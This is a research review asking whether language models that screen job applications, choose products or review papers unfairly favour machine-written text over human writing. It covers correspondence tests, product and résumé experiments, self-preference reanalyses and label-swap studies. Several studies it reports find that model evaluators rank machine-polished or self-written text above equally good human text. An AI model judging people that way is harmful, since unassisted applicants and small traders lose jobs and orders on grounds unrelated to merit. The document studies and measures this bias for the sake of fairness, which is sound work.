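# When AI Systems Favour Machines over People: Is It Discrimination?

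## The question and the cases it covers

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then produce and judge text. People use them to write product descriptions and job applications, and organisations use them to choose between such texts. In experiments published since 2024, models choosing between two options have tended to pick the one with the machine-written description. In *AI–AI bias* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), the best-known study of the effect, Laurito, Davis and colleagues warned that models in decision-making roles may spread "implicit discrimination against humans as a class".

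This is an unusual use of the word "discrimination", which normally means treating some groups of people, such as women, Muslims or workers over fifty, worse than others. Here the disadvantaged group would be humanity as a whole. The favoured party would be either a machine or a person helped by one, and the difference between these two cases matters a good deal.

### Models that judge

In this report, an "evaluator" is a model that chooses, scores or ranks the options it is given. An "AI agent" is a model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little human direction. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses a model to make or prepare its decisions. A model "prefers" a text if it picks that text more often than the alternative. The term implies nothing about whether the model has likes or motives.

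Employers already use AI to evaluate job applicants. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,900 HR professionals by SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, more than in any other part of personnel work, and that screening and matching résumés was among the most common uses. Companies that sell hiring software, and so have an interest in the results, publish higher figures. One of them, Greenhouse, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers already use AI to conduct structured interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse also reports that only about three in a hundred applications reach an interview, so the person or system that does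 the first sorting decides the outcome for nearly everyone.

Models also choose products. A shopper can ask an assistant which of two to buy, and an agent with access to a payment account can place the order without asking the shopper again.

### The correspondence test

Laurito and colleagues took their method from labour economics. In a correspondence test, researchers send employers matched, fictitious applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the applicant's name, and then count the invitations to interview. Laurito and colleagues modelled their study on Carlsson and Rooth's *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data* (2007). Carlsson and Rooth answered real job advertisements with applications that showed identical skills, and randomly assigned each a Swedish-sounding or Middle Eastern-sounding name. Applications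 with Swedish-sounding names received fifty percent more callbacks.

In their follow-up, *Is It Your Foreign Name or Foreign Qualifications?* (2008), Carlsson and Rooth sent each of 1,314 employers an application from an "Erik Karlsson" and an equally good one from another Swedish-born man with a name such as Ali Hassan. A third application came from an immigrant with foreign qualifications. 728 employers invited neither of the Swedish-born men, 280 invited both, 265 invited only Erik, and 41 invited only the man with the Middle Eastern name. The callback rates were therefore 41% for Erik and 24% for the other man.

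The design's strength is that the researcher sees exactly what the employer sees. In ordinary hiring data, a gap between two groups might reflect a difference in experience or education that the employer noticed and the statistician did not. Here the researcher wrote the applications, so they contain no differences that the researcher doesn't know about.

The test has limits that also apply to machines. It cannot show why the employer preferred Erik. He may dislike the other group, or he may be discriminating statistically, treating a name as evidence about the individual because of what he believes is typical of the group. *Artifactual Evidence of Discrimination in Correspondence Studies?* (Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth, 2013) examines a subtler problem. Suppose employers invite anyone likely to meet a certain threshold, and think the hidden qualities of one group vary more than those of the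 other. If the fictitious applications are mediocre, the more variable group has a better chance of meeting the threshold, so a gap appears even though employers think the two groups equally good on average and dislike neither. When the paper corrected for this in data that included the 2007 study, the ethnic gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to roughly the nine to ten found in a later, more detailed experiment, so the discrimination was real but smaller than the standard method had indicated.

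In a more recent Swedish test, the sociologists Magnus Bygren and Moa Bursell sent out more than 7,000 fictitious job applications between 2013 and 2018. Foreign names made no difference for cleaning and driving jobs but did for teaching and IT technician jobs, according to The Local's *Men with foreign names hit hardest by hiring bias in Sweden* (2026). Bygren added that discrimination is strongest at first contact and weakens once the applicant has met the employer. Employers are now handing that first stage to AI models.

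Laurito and colleagues applied the test to models by giving a model the employer's role. Instead of job applications, it compared pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. It was not told who had written which. Style was therefore the only sign of group membership, whereas the Swedish studies had used names. The experimenters measured how the choice changed with the style, not whether evaluators recognised machine writing.

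This substitution makes bias harder to isolate. A researcher can change the name on an application and leave every other word alone, but changing the style means writing a new text, and the machine's text may simply be the better advertisement. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed the same kinds of pairs to human research assistants, and counted as bias only the margin by which models chose the machine-written text more often than the humans did. "AI–AI bias" refers to that margin. Only thirteen assistants took part, and the paper describes this part of the work as preliminary.

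A second difference from the Swedish design is that Carlsson and Rooth's employers believed they were choosing between two people, while an evaluator comparing two descriptions of the same product is choosing between texts. Who would lose by that choice depends on whom each text represents in real life.

### Suppliers, applicants and tools

In the supplier case, a hotel chain uses an AI purchasing agent to buy towels. It receives two offers with the same price, quality and delivery date. The owner of a small textile firm wrote one, and an AI agent that trades with little human direction wrote the other. The purchasing agent chooses the second because of how it is written. The human trader has lost to something that is not a person, although a company may own it. This is the more speculative of the two scenarios that Laurito and colleagues present. They imagine AI agents coming to deal mostly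 with one another, while human traders lack access to the models whose prose would get their offers considered.

In the applicant case, two bookkeepers with the same training and experience apply for one job. One writes her own cover letter, while the other has a model write his, and the employer's evaluator ranks him first. She is an "unassisted person", someone who writes without a model's help, and she loses to another human. Laurito and colleagues consider this scenario more immediate because it requires only that more people use models as assistants. They expect it to produce a "gate tax", the price people must pay for AI writing help to be judged on equal terms. Applicants who cannot pay lose the job. Laurito and colleagues think those who do pay are also worse off, because they have spent money to avoid a fault in someone else's software.

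Most job seekers already report using AI tools for their applications (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*), so unassisted people may soon be a minority among applicants. This makes it more important to consider a case where both bookkeepers use a model, but she uses a small free one that runs on her laptop while he pays for a commercial service. In this tool case, the user of the less favoured model is disadvantaged.

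Pagan and colleagues tested the tool case. They had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs, and had nine models score the results. The evaluators consistently gave lower scores to letters from the two small models that applicants could run at home. Several also favoured themselves, scoring their own letters above their usual mark. When evaluators could read the candidate's CV alongside the letter, the differences were modest, and the most favoured writing model's advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. These differences could still change who got through. When strong candidates had letters from one model and weaker candidates from another, the worst pairing displaced about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates.

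Laurito and colleagues group the first two cases together when they write that models will favour both AI agents and "LLM-assisted humans" over ordinary humans. But the phrase "against humans as a class" properly fits only the supplier case. In the applicant case the favoured candidate is also human, and nobody submits human prose in the tool case.

A verdict on one case may not settle the others. If discrimination requires a comparator, a person whose better treatment shows that someone else was treated worse, then the supplier case cannot be discrimination, because an AI agent is not a person. The applicant case still can be. Similarly, someone might object to the applicant case because poorer people cannot afford good models. That objection does not apply to a prosperous textile firm that loses an order to an AI agent, but it may well apply to the tool case, where a person loses the job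 because they used the cheap model.

The losing side's options also differ. The unassisted bookkeeper can pay for a model. The bookkeeper with the wrong model has to guess which evaluator the employer uses and what it favours. If the best models really are closed to outsiders, the human trader can do nothing.

The biases need not occur together. An evaluator that favoured all machine prose equally would harm the unassisted applicant but treat users of different models alike. One that favoured only its own prose would disadvantage unaided writers and users of rival models equally. Evidence for the applicant case is therefore weak evidence for the tool case, and vice versa.

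### How this differs from bias by race or sex

Most research on unfairness in automated hiring examines whether models treat people worse because of their race or sex, and they often do. Pagan and colleagues cite work in which models used to search through candidates favoured names associated with white people and with women, and Black men's names fared worst. Race and sex are long-established categories, and the worry is that models have learned people's prejudices from what they wrote. The distinction between human and machine prose is new, and it can separate two applications from the same person, who may write one alone and the next with a machine's help.

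The two problems may still overlap. Human writing sometimes carries marks of class, nationality or schooling that machine writing mostly lacks. An evaluator that penalised those marks would appear biased against human prose in general, when it was in fact penalising the writing of particular groups. Laurito and colleagues guess that the effect is part social prejudice and part a response to machine style as such, but their experiments cannot separate the two. If social prejudice is a large part, the people who lose most could be those least able to pay for a good model, and much of the problem would be the familiar one of discrimination between groups of people.

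### Bias, discrimination and wrong

Experiments can show whether an AI system has a bias, but not whether that bias is discrimination, or whether it is wrong or unlawful.

Not every bias is discrimination. Laurito and colleagues found that some models favour whichever option comes first. In the film experiment, GPT-4 chose the first of the two options about 73% of the time. An applicant whose letter came second could fairly complain that the procedure was sloppy, but hardly anyone would call it discrimination. Laurito and colleagues use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean roughly a consequential pattern of choice that depends on who the candidate is and on nothing else relevant to the choice. Whether such a pattern is enough to count as discrimination is debatable.

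Not every wrong in hiring involves discrimination. An employer who promises to read every application and then deletes half of them unread has wronged the applicants, whoever they are. Discrimination law forbids only worse treatment based on protected grounds, which are characteristics such as race or age, and an employer can act unfairly without relying on any of them.

In the Swedish studies, answering one of the three questions nearly answers the other two. Ethnic origin is a protected ground, and, as Carlsson and colleagues note, the law in many countries counts a gap in callbacks as discrimination whether it comes from dislike or statistical inference. Once the experimenters had measured the gap, there was little left to dispute except its size. But measuring a preference for machine prose leaves open whether humans, or people who write their own letters, are the kind of group that can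 suffer discrimination, and whether a machine can commit it.

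## Evidence that models favour machine-written text

### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models then wrote a rival text for each item: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model also acted as an evaluator, judging its own writing and that of the other four.

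The experimenters tried to give the models the same facts that the human writers had. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked only from that list. For papers, the model received the full text without the abstract. It also received a length limit, because otherwise its abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries are less well matched, since the model received only the title and the year.

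The evaluator then saw both texts with a request like one a user might make, such as to recommend one of two products on a marketplace or one of two papers for a literature review. Each pair went to the evaluator twice, once in each order. Human judges read pairs of the same kind without knowing who had written which text. They saw only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the comparison with people covers two of the five writing models:

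| Text | Written by | Models chose the machine version | People chose the machine version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The effect is very large for products and much smaller for the other two categories, and it disappears for film summaries written by GPT-3.5. Both people and models chose GPT-4's texts more often than GPT-3.5's in all three categories, so their tastes overlap to some extent.

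In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recalculated the results for all 75 combinations of writer, evaluator and type of text from the experimenters' public files, and every one matched the published value. Each run used 93 papers rather than the stated 100. For products, all five evaluators favoured machine-written text more than the human judges did, by between 26 and 59 points.

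Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own text more than the other models did, and found that it mostly did not. After adjusting for how often all evaluators chose each writer's text and how much each evaluator favoured machine text in general, models favoured their own text by 1.9 points, which is within the range of chance. The study would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. All five evaluators chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. The evaluators' preferences were therefore similar, and an applicant who used a weaker model would lose to one who used a stronger model, whichever of these evaluators the employer used. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in the question, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

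### Why the gap is the measure

The last column of the table shows the AI–AI bias. Laurito and colleagues reason that if machine prose contains real signs of quality, people should respond to them too, so the rate at which people prefer it is a plausible upper limit on how much quality contributes to the models' preference. For GPT-4's abstracts that limit is 61%, and the remaining 17 points are the estimated bias.

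This estimate depends on a very small human panel. Of the thirteen research assistants, six judged each type of text. They came from an online job board and were not actually shopping or reviewing literature. They could also say that they had no preference, whereas the models had to pick. With six judges, one person's unusual taste can shift the average by several points. I expect the 53-point gap for products would remain with a larger panel, but the 12-point gap for films might not.

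The measure also leaves out any bias that models share with people. If the polish of machine prose sways human readers too, their 61% already includes some of that bias, and subtracting it makes the models look less biased than they are.

The order of the options complicates the figures further. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Imagine an evaluator that picks whatever comes first in 80% of comparisons, and in the other 20% picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Since each pair appears in both orders, the machine text comes first half the time, and the evaluator chooses it at a rate of

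0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

The experimenters would record a mild preference of 58%, even though the evaluator chose the machine text 90% of the time when order did not decide its choice. Order effects of this kind therefore reduce the measured preference rather than create one. They are also common, and in the runs where the files record positions, Żatuchin found that order alone decided a median of 40% of items.

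The 90% figure is not necessarily the "true" one, because the evaluator may choose by order precisely when it has little preference between the texts. For a trader whose offer goes to such an evaluator once, in a random position, the relevant rate is 58%.

### Résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, provides the closest evidence on the applicant case. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were widely used, and replaced only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then compared its summary with the human one and chose the stronger candidate.

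Xu and colleagues measure bias in two ways, both taken from research on fair algorithms. Statistical parity compares how often the evaluator chooses its own text with how often it chooses the person's:

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0)

S = 1 means that the evaluator wrote the summary and S = 0 that a person did. Y′ = 1 means that the evaluator chose it, and the upright bar means "given that". An evaluator with no preference scores zero. A positive score may still be innocent, however, because the model may simply write clearer summaries. Equal opportunity therefore looks only at summaries that really are the better of their pair, which the formula marks with Y = 1:

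P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Suppose an evaluator picks its own summary 95% of the time when its own is better, but picks the human summary only 40% of the time when the human one is better. Its equal-opportunity bias is the difference between these rates, 0.55.

Nobody can observe quality directly, so Xu and colleagues approximated it in two ways. They ran a regression that controlled for measurable features of the text, such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They also recruited 18 people online to compare summaries without knowing their source. Three people judged each of six match-ups, and each person compared 30 pairs.

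The six strongest results on statistical parity were between 0.93 and 0.98, and the regression reduced them to between 0.67 and 0.82. Smaller models showed much less bias: 0.28 for Mistral-7B, 0.12 for a three-billion-parameter Llama and roughly zero for a one-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers checked three of the large models against the human annotators, and all three favoured their own summaries even in pairs where the annotators thought the human summary was better.

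These scores are easy to misread. A bias of 0.67 is a difference between two probabilities. Exactly one summary wins each pair, so if the model picks its own with probability p, it picks the human one with probability 1 − p, and p − (1 − p) = 0.67 gives p = 0.835. The model chooses its own text about 83.5% of the time, or five times as often as the person's. The regression results agree: the coefficient for GPT-4-turbo, 1.616, converts to probabilities of 0.834 and 0.166. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's 0.82 means that it picks its own text 91% of the time. Pagan and colleagues cite the range as models favouring their own résumés "67–82% of the time", which understates it. (The conversion does not work for the annotators' version, where the two probabilities come from different pairs and need not add up to one.)

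Despite the paper's title, this part of the experiment cannot show that models prefer *their own* writing, because the only machine-written text each model evaluated was its own. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their summaries with those of other models, they did not consistently favour their own. After the controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 0.12 over GPT-4o's and 0.16 over Llama's, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 0.18, and Llama showed little preference either way. These results fit the shared preference in the product data better than a general preference for their own writing.

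A more serious problem is that the evaluator saw only the two summaries, while the model wrote its version from the whole résumé. In one sample pair, the applicant asks for a customer service job and mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary lists a university degree, fluency in Twi and experience as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An employer who saw only these two summaries would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's. The regression controls for word counts and overlap scores, which can remove some of this advantage but probably not all of it.

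Xu and colleagues ran a second version that largely deals with this, telling the models to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing any information. For the six large models, the bias after controls fell to between 0.47 and 0.69, which is still large and means the models chose the polished version about 73% to 84% of the time. This is the better estimate for applicants who write a draft and ask a model to tidy it up.

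The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how such preferences would affect a shortlist. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the evaluator, and asked the evaluator to pick four of the ten entries. An unbiased evaluator would pick two entries with human summaries on average. The advantage of the machine summaries, averaged over three evaluators, ranged from 23% to 60% across occupations. It was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the motor trade.

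The paper describes machine summaries as 23% to 60% "more likely to be shortlisted", but its chart plots the machine percentage minus the human percentage. If those are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means that machine summaries took 80% of the places, four times the human share. The simulation is also harsher than most real hiring, because the evaluator again saw only the summaries. Xu and colleagues were able to shrink the underlying bias considerably with simple changes to the evaluation procedure.

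### Is the machine text simply better?

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal that published the original study, objects that some of the measured bias could be a response to a genuine difference in quality. Models write fluently and concisely, while human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished even when their substance is equal. Yu asks for tests with expert human writers and adds that, if developers train models to imitate effective communication, a preference for such writing may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. In that case, it is unclear whether to correct the evaluator or give more people access to writing models. Yu also questions whether the models respond to authorship at all or only to style.

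*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) says that experts typically wrote the product descriptions and the abstracts, since online sellers often hire professionals and scientists work hard on their abstracts. This is persuasive for the abstracts. Wikipedia volunteers wrote the film summaries, which make up more than half of all the texts. The reply defends these summaries because other sites often reuse them, but they were never meant to sell anything.

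Their main argument concerns what "effective" means. They defined bias as how much more models favour machine-written text than people do, because models might have learned to write in ways that people like. They still found bias by this measure. They argue that dropping the human standard and saying that models are simply better than people at communicating with AI agents would only restate the danger, because human traders would still lose.

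Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the evaluator's task was to choose a product, and a well-written description is poor evidence of a good product. This seems right for towels but is less clear for jobs. A cover letter may show something about the applicant's care or writing ability, although one that a model wrote shows much less of either.

The dispute therefore depends on whether human judges are the right standard of quality. There is a good case that they are, because the evaluator acts for a human shopper or employer, and a preference that no human client shares needs some other justification. Researchers use the same standard for biases unrelated to authorship. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for instance, tested whether models favour answers formatted with headings and bullet points, and counted as bias only the amount by which they exceeded the human preference. Human annotators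 chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The fifth, GPT-4o, stayed close to the human rate, so its preference may reflect real readability. This study's human sample was even smaller, with two annotators and 30 pairs.

But human preference depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the machine wrote. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for purely human-written and purely machine-written ones. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find model-improved scientific prose clearer and more exciting, though they often preferred the original and disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy. An evaluator that favoured lightly edited text would match the preferences of many human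 readers.

People can also be biased against machine-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used admissions officers' ratings to calibrate a measure of essay quality, and found that quality rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, particularly among international applicants. Yet AI-written essays were at a disadvantage. If readers mark down prose that sounds machine-written, regardless of its quality, then part of the gap between models' and people's preferences comes from human bias against machines. Hiding the source does not fully prevent this, because readers guess. Most participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* had a hunch about which text came from a model, though they were not very sure.

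A better standard would be an outcome, such as whether the buyer was satisfied with the product or whether the person hired did the job well. Neither Laurito and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues could use one, because both texts in each pair described the same product or the same person. An advantage of this design is that the product or candidate described in the better text was no more deserving than the one described in the other.

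### Newer models and contrary results

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times. Laurito and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Later studies test newer models or other kinds of text, and their results are mixed.

The strongest sign that the preference persists comes from simulated peer review. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write a competing paper on the same topic as each of 100 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the current version of the study, GPT-5.5 scored the machine paper higher in 47% of pairs and the human paper higher in 19%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured the machine papers. The system predicted its papers' experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers capped the claimed improvements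 at those of the matching human paper.

Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science then judged 15 pairs without knowing which papers were machine-written. Unlike the models, they preferred the human paper, choosing it 57% of the time and the machine paper 33%. Li and colleagues had picked the 15 pairs in which the models favoured the machine paper most. Disagreement is most likely in such pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the other 85. Their polishing test is more informative about style. When a model rewrote 40% of a human paper while preserving its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6.

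Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for a bias towards machine-written text in real peer review and mostly failed to find it. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews contained substantial machine-written text, across more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. The bias seemed at first to be present, because ICLR reviewers who used a model scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, on a ten-point scale, but scored model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

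Paper quality largely explained why reviewers who used models were more lenient towards model-assisted papers. These reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more often weak. When Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper, the extra leniency shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. One of their regressions still found some favouritism among papers of middling quality, so the study does not fully rule it out. Even so, reviewers who used models gave model-assisted papers lower average marks than human-written ones (4.78 against 5.37).

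This does not refute the laboratory findings, because a person could overrule the model in each of those reviews and the papers differed in much more than their prose. It does show that a preference found in matched pairs does not necessarily determine outcomes when the model evaluates a whole paper and a person supervises the review.

Studies of creative writing conflict. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), models scoring unlabelled stories strongly favoured the machine-written ones, and their scores did not match human ratings. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between unlabelled literary passages showed no preference, picking the machine-written one 49.5% to 49.7% of the time. For summaries, *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written versions to human ones, including those written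 by other models and by smaller ones. The preference was stronger when the two versions shared less wording.

In shopping, the effect appears far smaller with newer models than the 89% in the original product test. According to MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, researchers at Columbia and Yale had models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet choose among eight products to meet a user's requirements. Replacing a human description with a machine-written one raised a product's market share by 2.69% on average, though most replacements made little difference. This may be because an agent with eight options and a list of requirements has more information to use than one comparing two descriptions of the same thing.

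There is no comparable test of recent models in hiring. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the changes to résumés that most destabilised models' verdicts. Pagan and colleagues, whose evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, expect applicants who write without AI to face a substantially larger disadvantage than those who use the wrong model. But they base this on the two older experiments, and their own included no human-written letters.

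## Whether the models respond to authorship or to style

On most definitions, discrimination is worse treatment because of membership in a group. An employer who rejects Ali Hassan's application because of the origin his name suggests meets that condition. An employer who rejects every letter with spelling mistakes does not obviously meet it, even if most such letters come from recent immigrants. The experiments with products and résumés show that models often choose machine-written text, but not whether they respond to its authorship or its style. Until that is clear, nobody can say whether the people who lose out do so because they are human.

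An evaluator might favour the kind of text it would write itself, or machine-style text from any model. It might also respond to a label such as "written by a human". An AI agent might behave differently when its instructions or the conversation suggest that it is dealing with a human rather than a machine.

These possibilities would disadvantage different people. If evaluators favoured machine style, a person who happened to write like a machine would lose nothing. Evaluators would disadvantage people for being human, or for having written without help, only if they responded to labels or beliefs about who wrote the text.

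### Their own text

The data behind the term "AI–AI bias" do not show that models recognise and reward their own work, though the term may suggest it. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain this figure, Żatuchin reassigned which evaluator counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an advantage at least as large. Of all the evaluators, the model that wrote the texts favoured them most in 4 of 15 cases, when chance alone would give three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, did not favour each other's texts either.

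The models' shared taste is far larger, with all five evaluators choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Żatuchin has a commercial interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts. A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only five models, none released after 2024.

Many other studies do report that models favour their own output. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four of them and found a flaw in how they measured it. Such studies typically count the cases where a model votes for its own answer although that answer was the worse one. But a question that a model answered badly is usually one it finds hard, so it may also judge other models' answers to that question badly. Roytburg and colleagues therefore swapped the judge's inferior answer for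 another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured the difference:

surplus = P(vote for its own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On one set of open-ended requests, a mid-sized Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 24.9% chance of its vote, a surplus of only 9.2 points over what it would have given another model's inferior answers. On a reading test, a smaller Qwen model had an apparent self-preference of 30% but a surplus of −6.5 points, so it was more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for its own. Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the earlier results lost their statistical significance, though some models kept a real surplus. All these comparisons set one model's answers against another's, so they bear on the tool case and do not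 explain away the preference for machine text over human text.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' prose from the comparison. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Although the wording was the same for every model, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. Some models scored their own selections higher and others scored theirs lower. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 on a seven-point scale.

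In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 90 essays and reports, then had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score them from 0 to 10. With no author named, the OpenAI model scored texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than the general pattern of scores predicted, and the Google model 0.55 points higher. The Anthropic model scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. With only three families, it is hard to separate a preference for a model's own family from other effects specific to a particular pairing of scorer and writer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Żatuchin's finding applies to every current model.

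### Machine style

If evaluators mostly share a taste, the next question is which qualities they favour. Pagan and colleagues have the most detailed data, covering 414,000 evaluations. They measured twenty properties of each cover letter, including length, vocabulary, readability, emotional tone and closeness in meaning to the job advertisement, and estimated how much each evaluator rewarded each property.

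When evaluators saw only the letter, closeness to the advertisement mattered most by far. Its average weight was 0.83, compared with 0.30 for readability, and all nine evaluators rewarded it. All nine also marked letters down for having many paragraphs or an angry tone. GPT-4o-mini's letters kept closest to the advertisement and were the second most favoured overall. But GPT-4o-mini itself gave closeness less weight than any other evaluator did, so its own preferences explain little of its letters' success.

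Pagan and colleagues then looked for a "fingerprint", something in a model's writing that evaluators reward but that is not captured by the twenty properties. They found little evidence of one. When evaluators saw both CV and letter, the measured properties explained almost exactly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did (0.910 against 0.911). The evaluators appear to respond to ordinary features of the text that anyone could in principle imitate.

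Models wrote all of these letters, however, so the analysis explains only why evaluators rank some models above others. It is a reasonable guess, though untested here, that the same features explain why evaluators prefer machine text to human text. Closeness to the advertisement is also partly a matter of relevance, since a letter that addresses the advertised duties is more useful to an employer than one that does not. Some of the apparent preference for machine prose may therefore be a preference for relevant content.

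Another explanation is that models favour text they find predictable. A language model predicts the next word, and its "perplexity" on a text is lower when it gives each word a higher probability, based on the words before it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback by teaching assistants with feedback by models, and found that model evaluators scored the models' feedback higher than human experts did and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. It attributes this to a preference reported in earlier research, in which evaluators gave higher marks to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar material would find similar prose predictable, which would explain why using a different model as judge does not remove the bias. If this explanation is right, model evaluators should also give higher marks to people who write very conventional prose and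 lower marks to models with an eccentric style.

A text with no label can still reveal its source. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the evaluator saw only the stories, and gave every machine-written one full marks for several qualities, including originality. It could not have been responding to an explicit label, but it may in effect have classed the stories as machine-written and rewarded them for that. To separate the effect of authorship from that of style, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only what the evaluator is told about its source.

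### Labels

For *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 different styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and thirteen models chose which version better fitted the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw the correct ones, and some saw GPT-4's passage labelled as human and Queneau's as machine-written.

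| Label on the machine-written passage | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | about 50% |
| AI (true) | 48% | 30% |
| Human (false) | 62% | 64% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 14 points and the models' by 34, both towards the text labelled as human. All thirteen models showed the effect. It persisted when the labels read simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it did not depend on Queneau's fame. It persisted even when the labels were "an award-winning AI" and "a human". In a second study, fourteen models judged passages written by all fourteen, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 26 points.

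One exercise forbids the letter "e". GPT-4's version contained nine e's, while the human translation of Queneau contained none. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was labelled as human. People, by contrast, chose it less often when it was labelled as human.

These are literary judgements, and a preference for human authors may be stronger in literature than in purchasing decisions. People also do not show this preference reliably. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories about equally whether the label named a human, an AI or nobody.

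The effect is much smaller with the latest models. Popov took four of his own documents that had never been online, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer, and changed only the filename shown to the model, such as "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT". On average, the OpenAI model scored the documents 0.09 points lower when the filename named an AI system than when it named Sergey or nobody, and the Google model scored them 0.20 points lower. The Anthropic model scored them 0.12 points higher. All three models scored the 90 machine-written texts higher under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

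The effect on individual documents was sometimes larger than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the chess overview 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival AI system than when it named no author, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower for the same change. An unpredictable effect as large as 0.77 points could matter more to an individual applicant than a small average one, but it would not consistently disadvantage humans.

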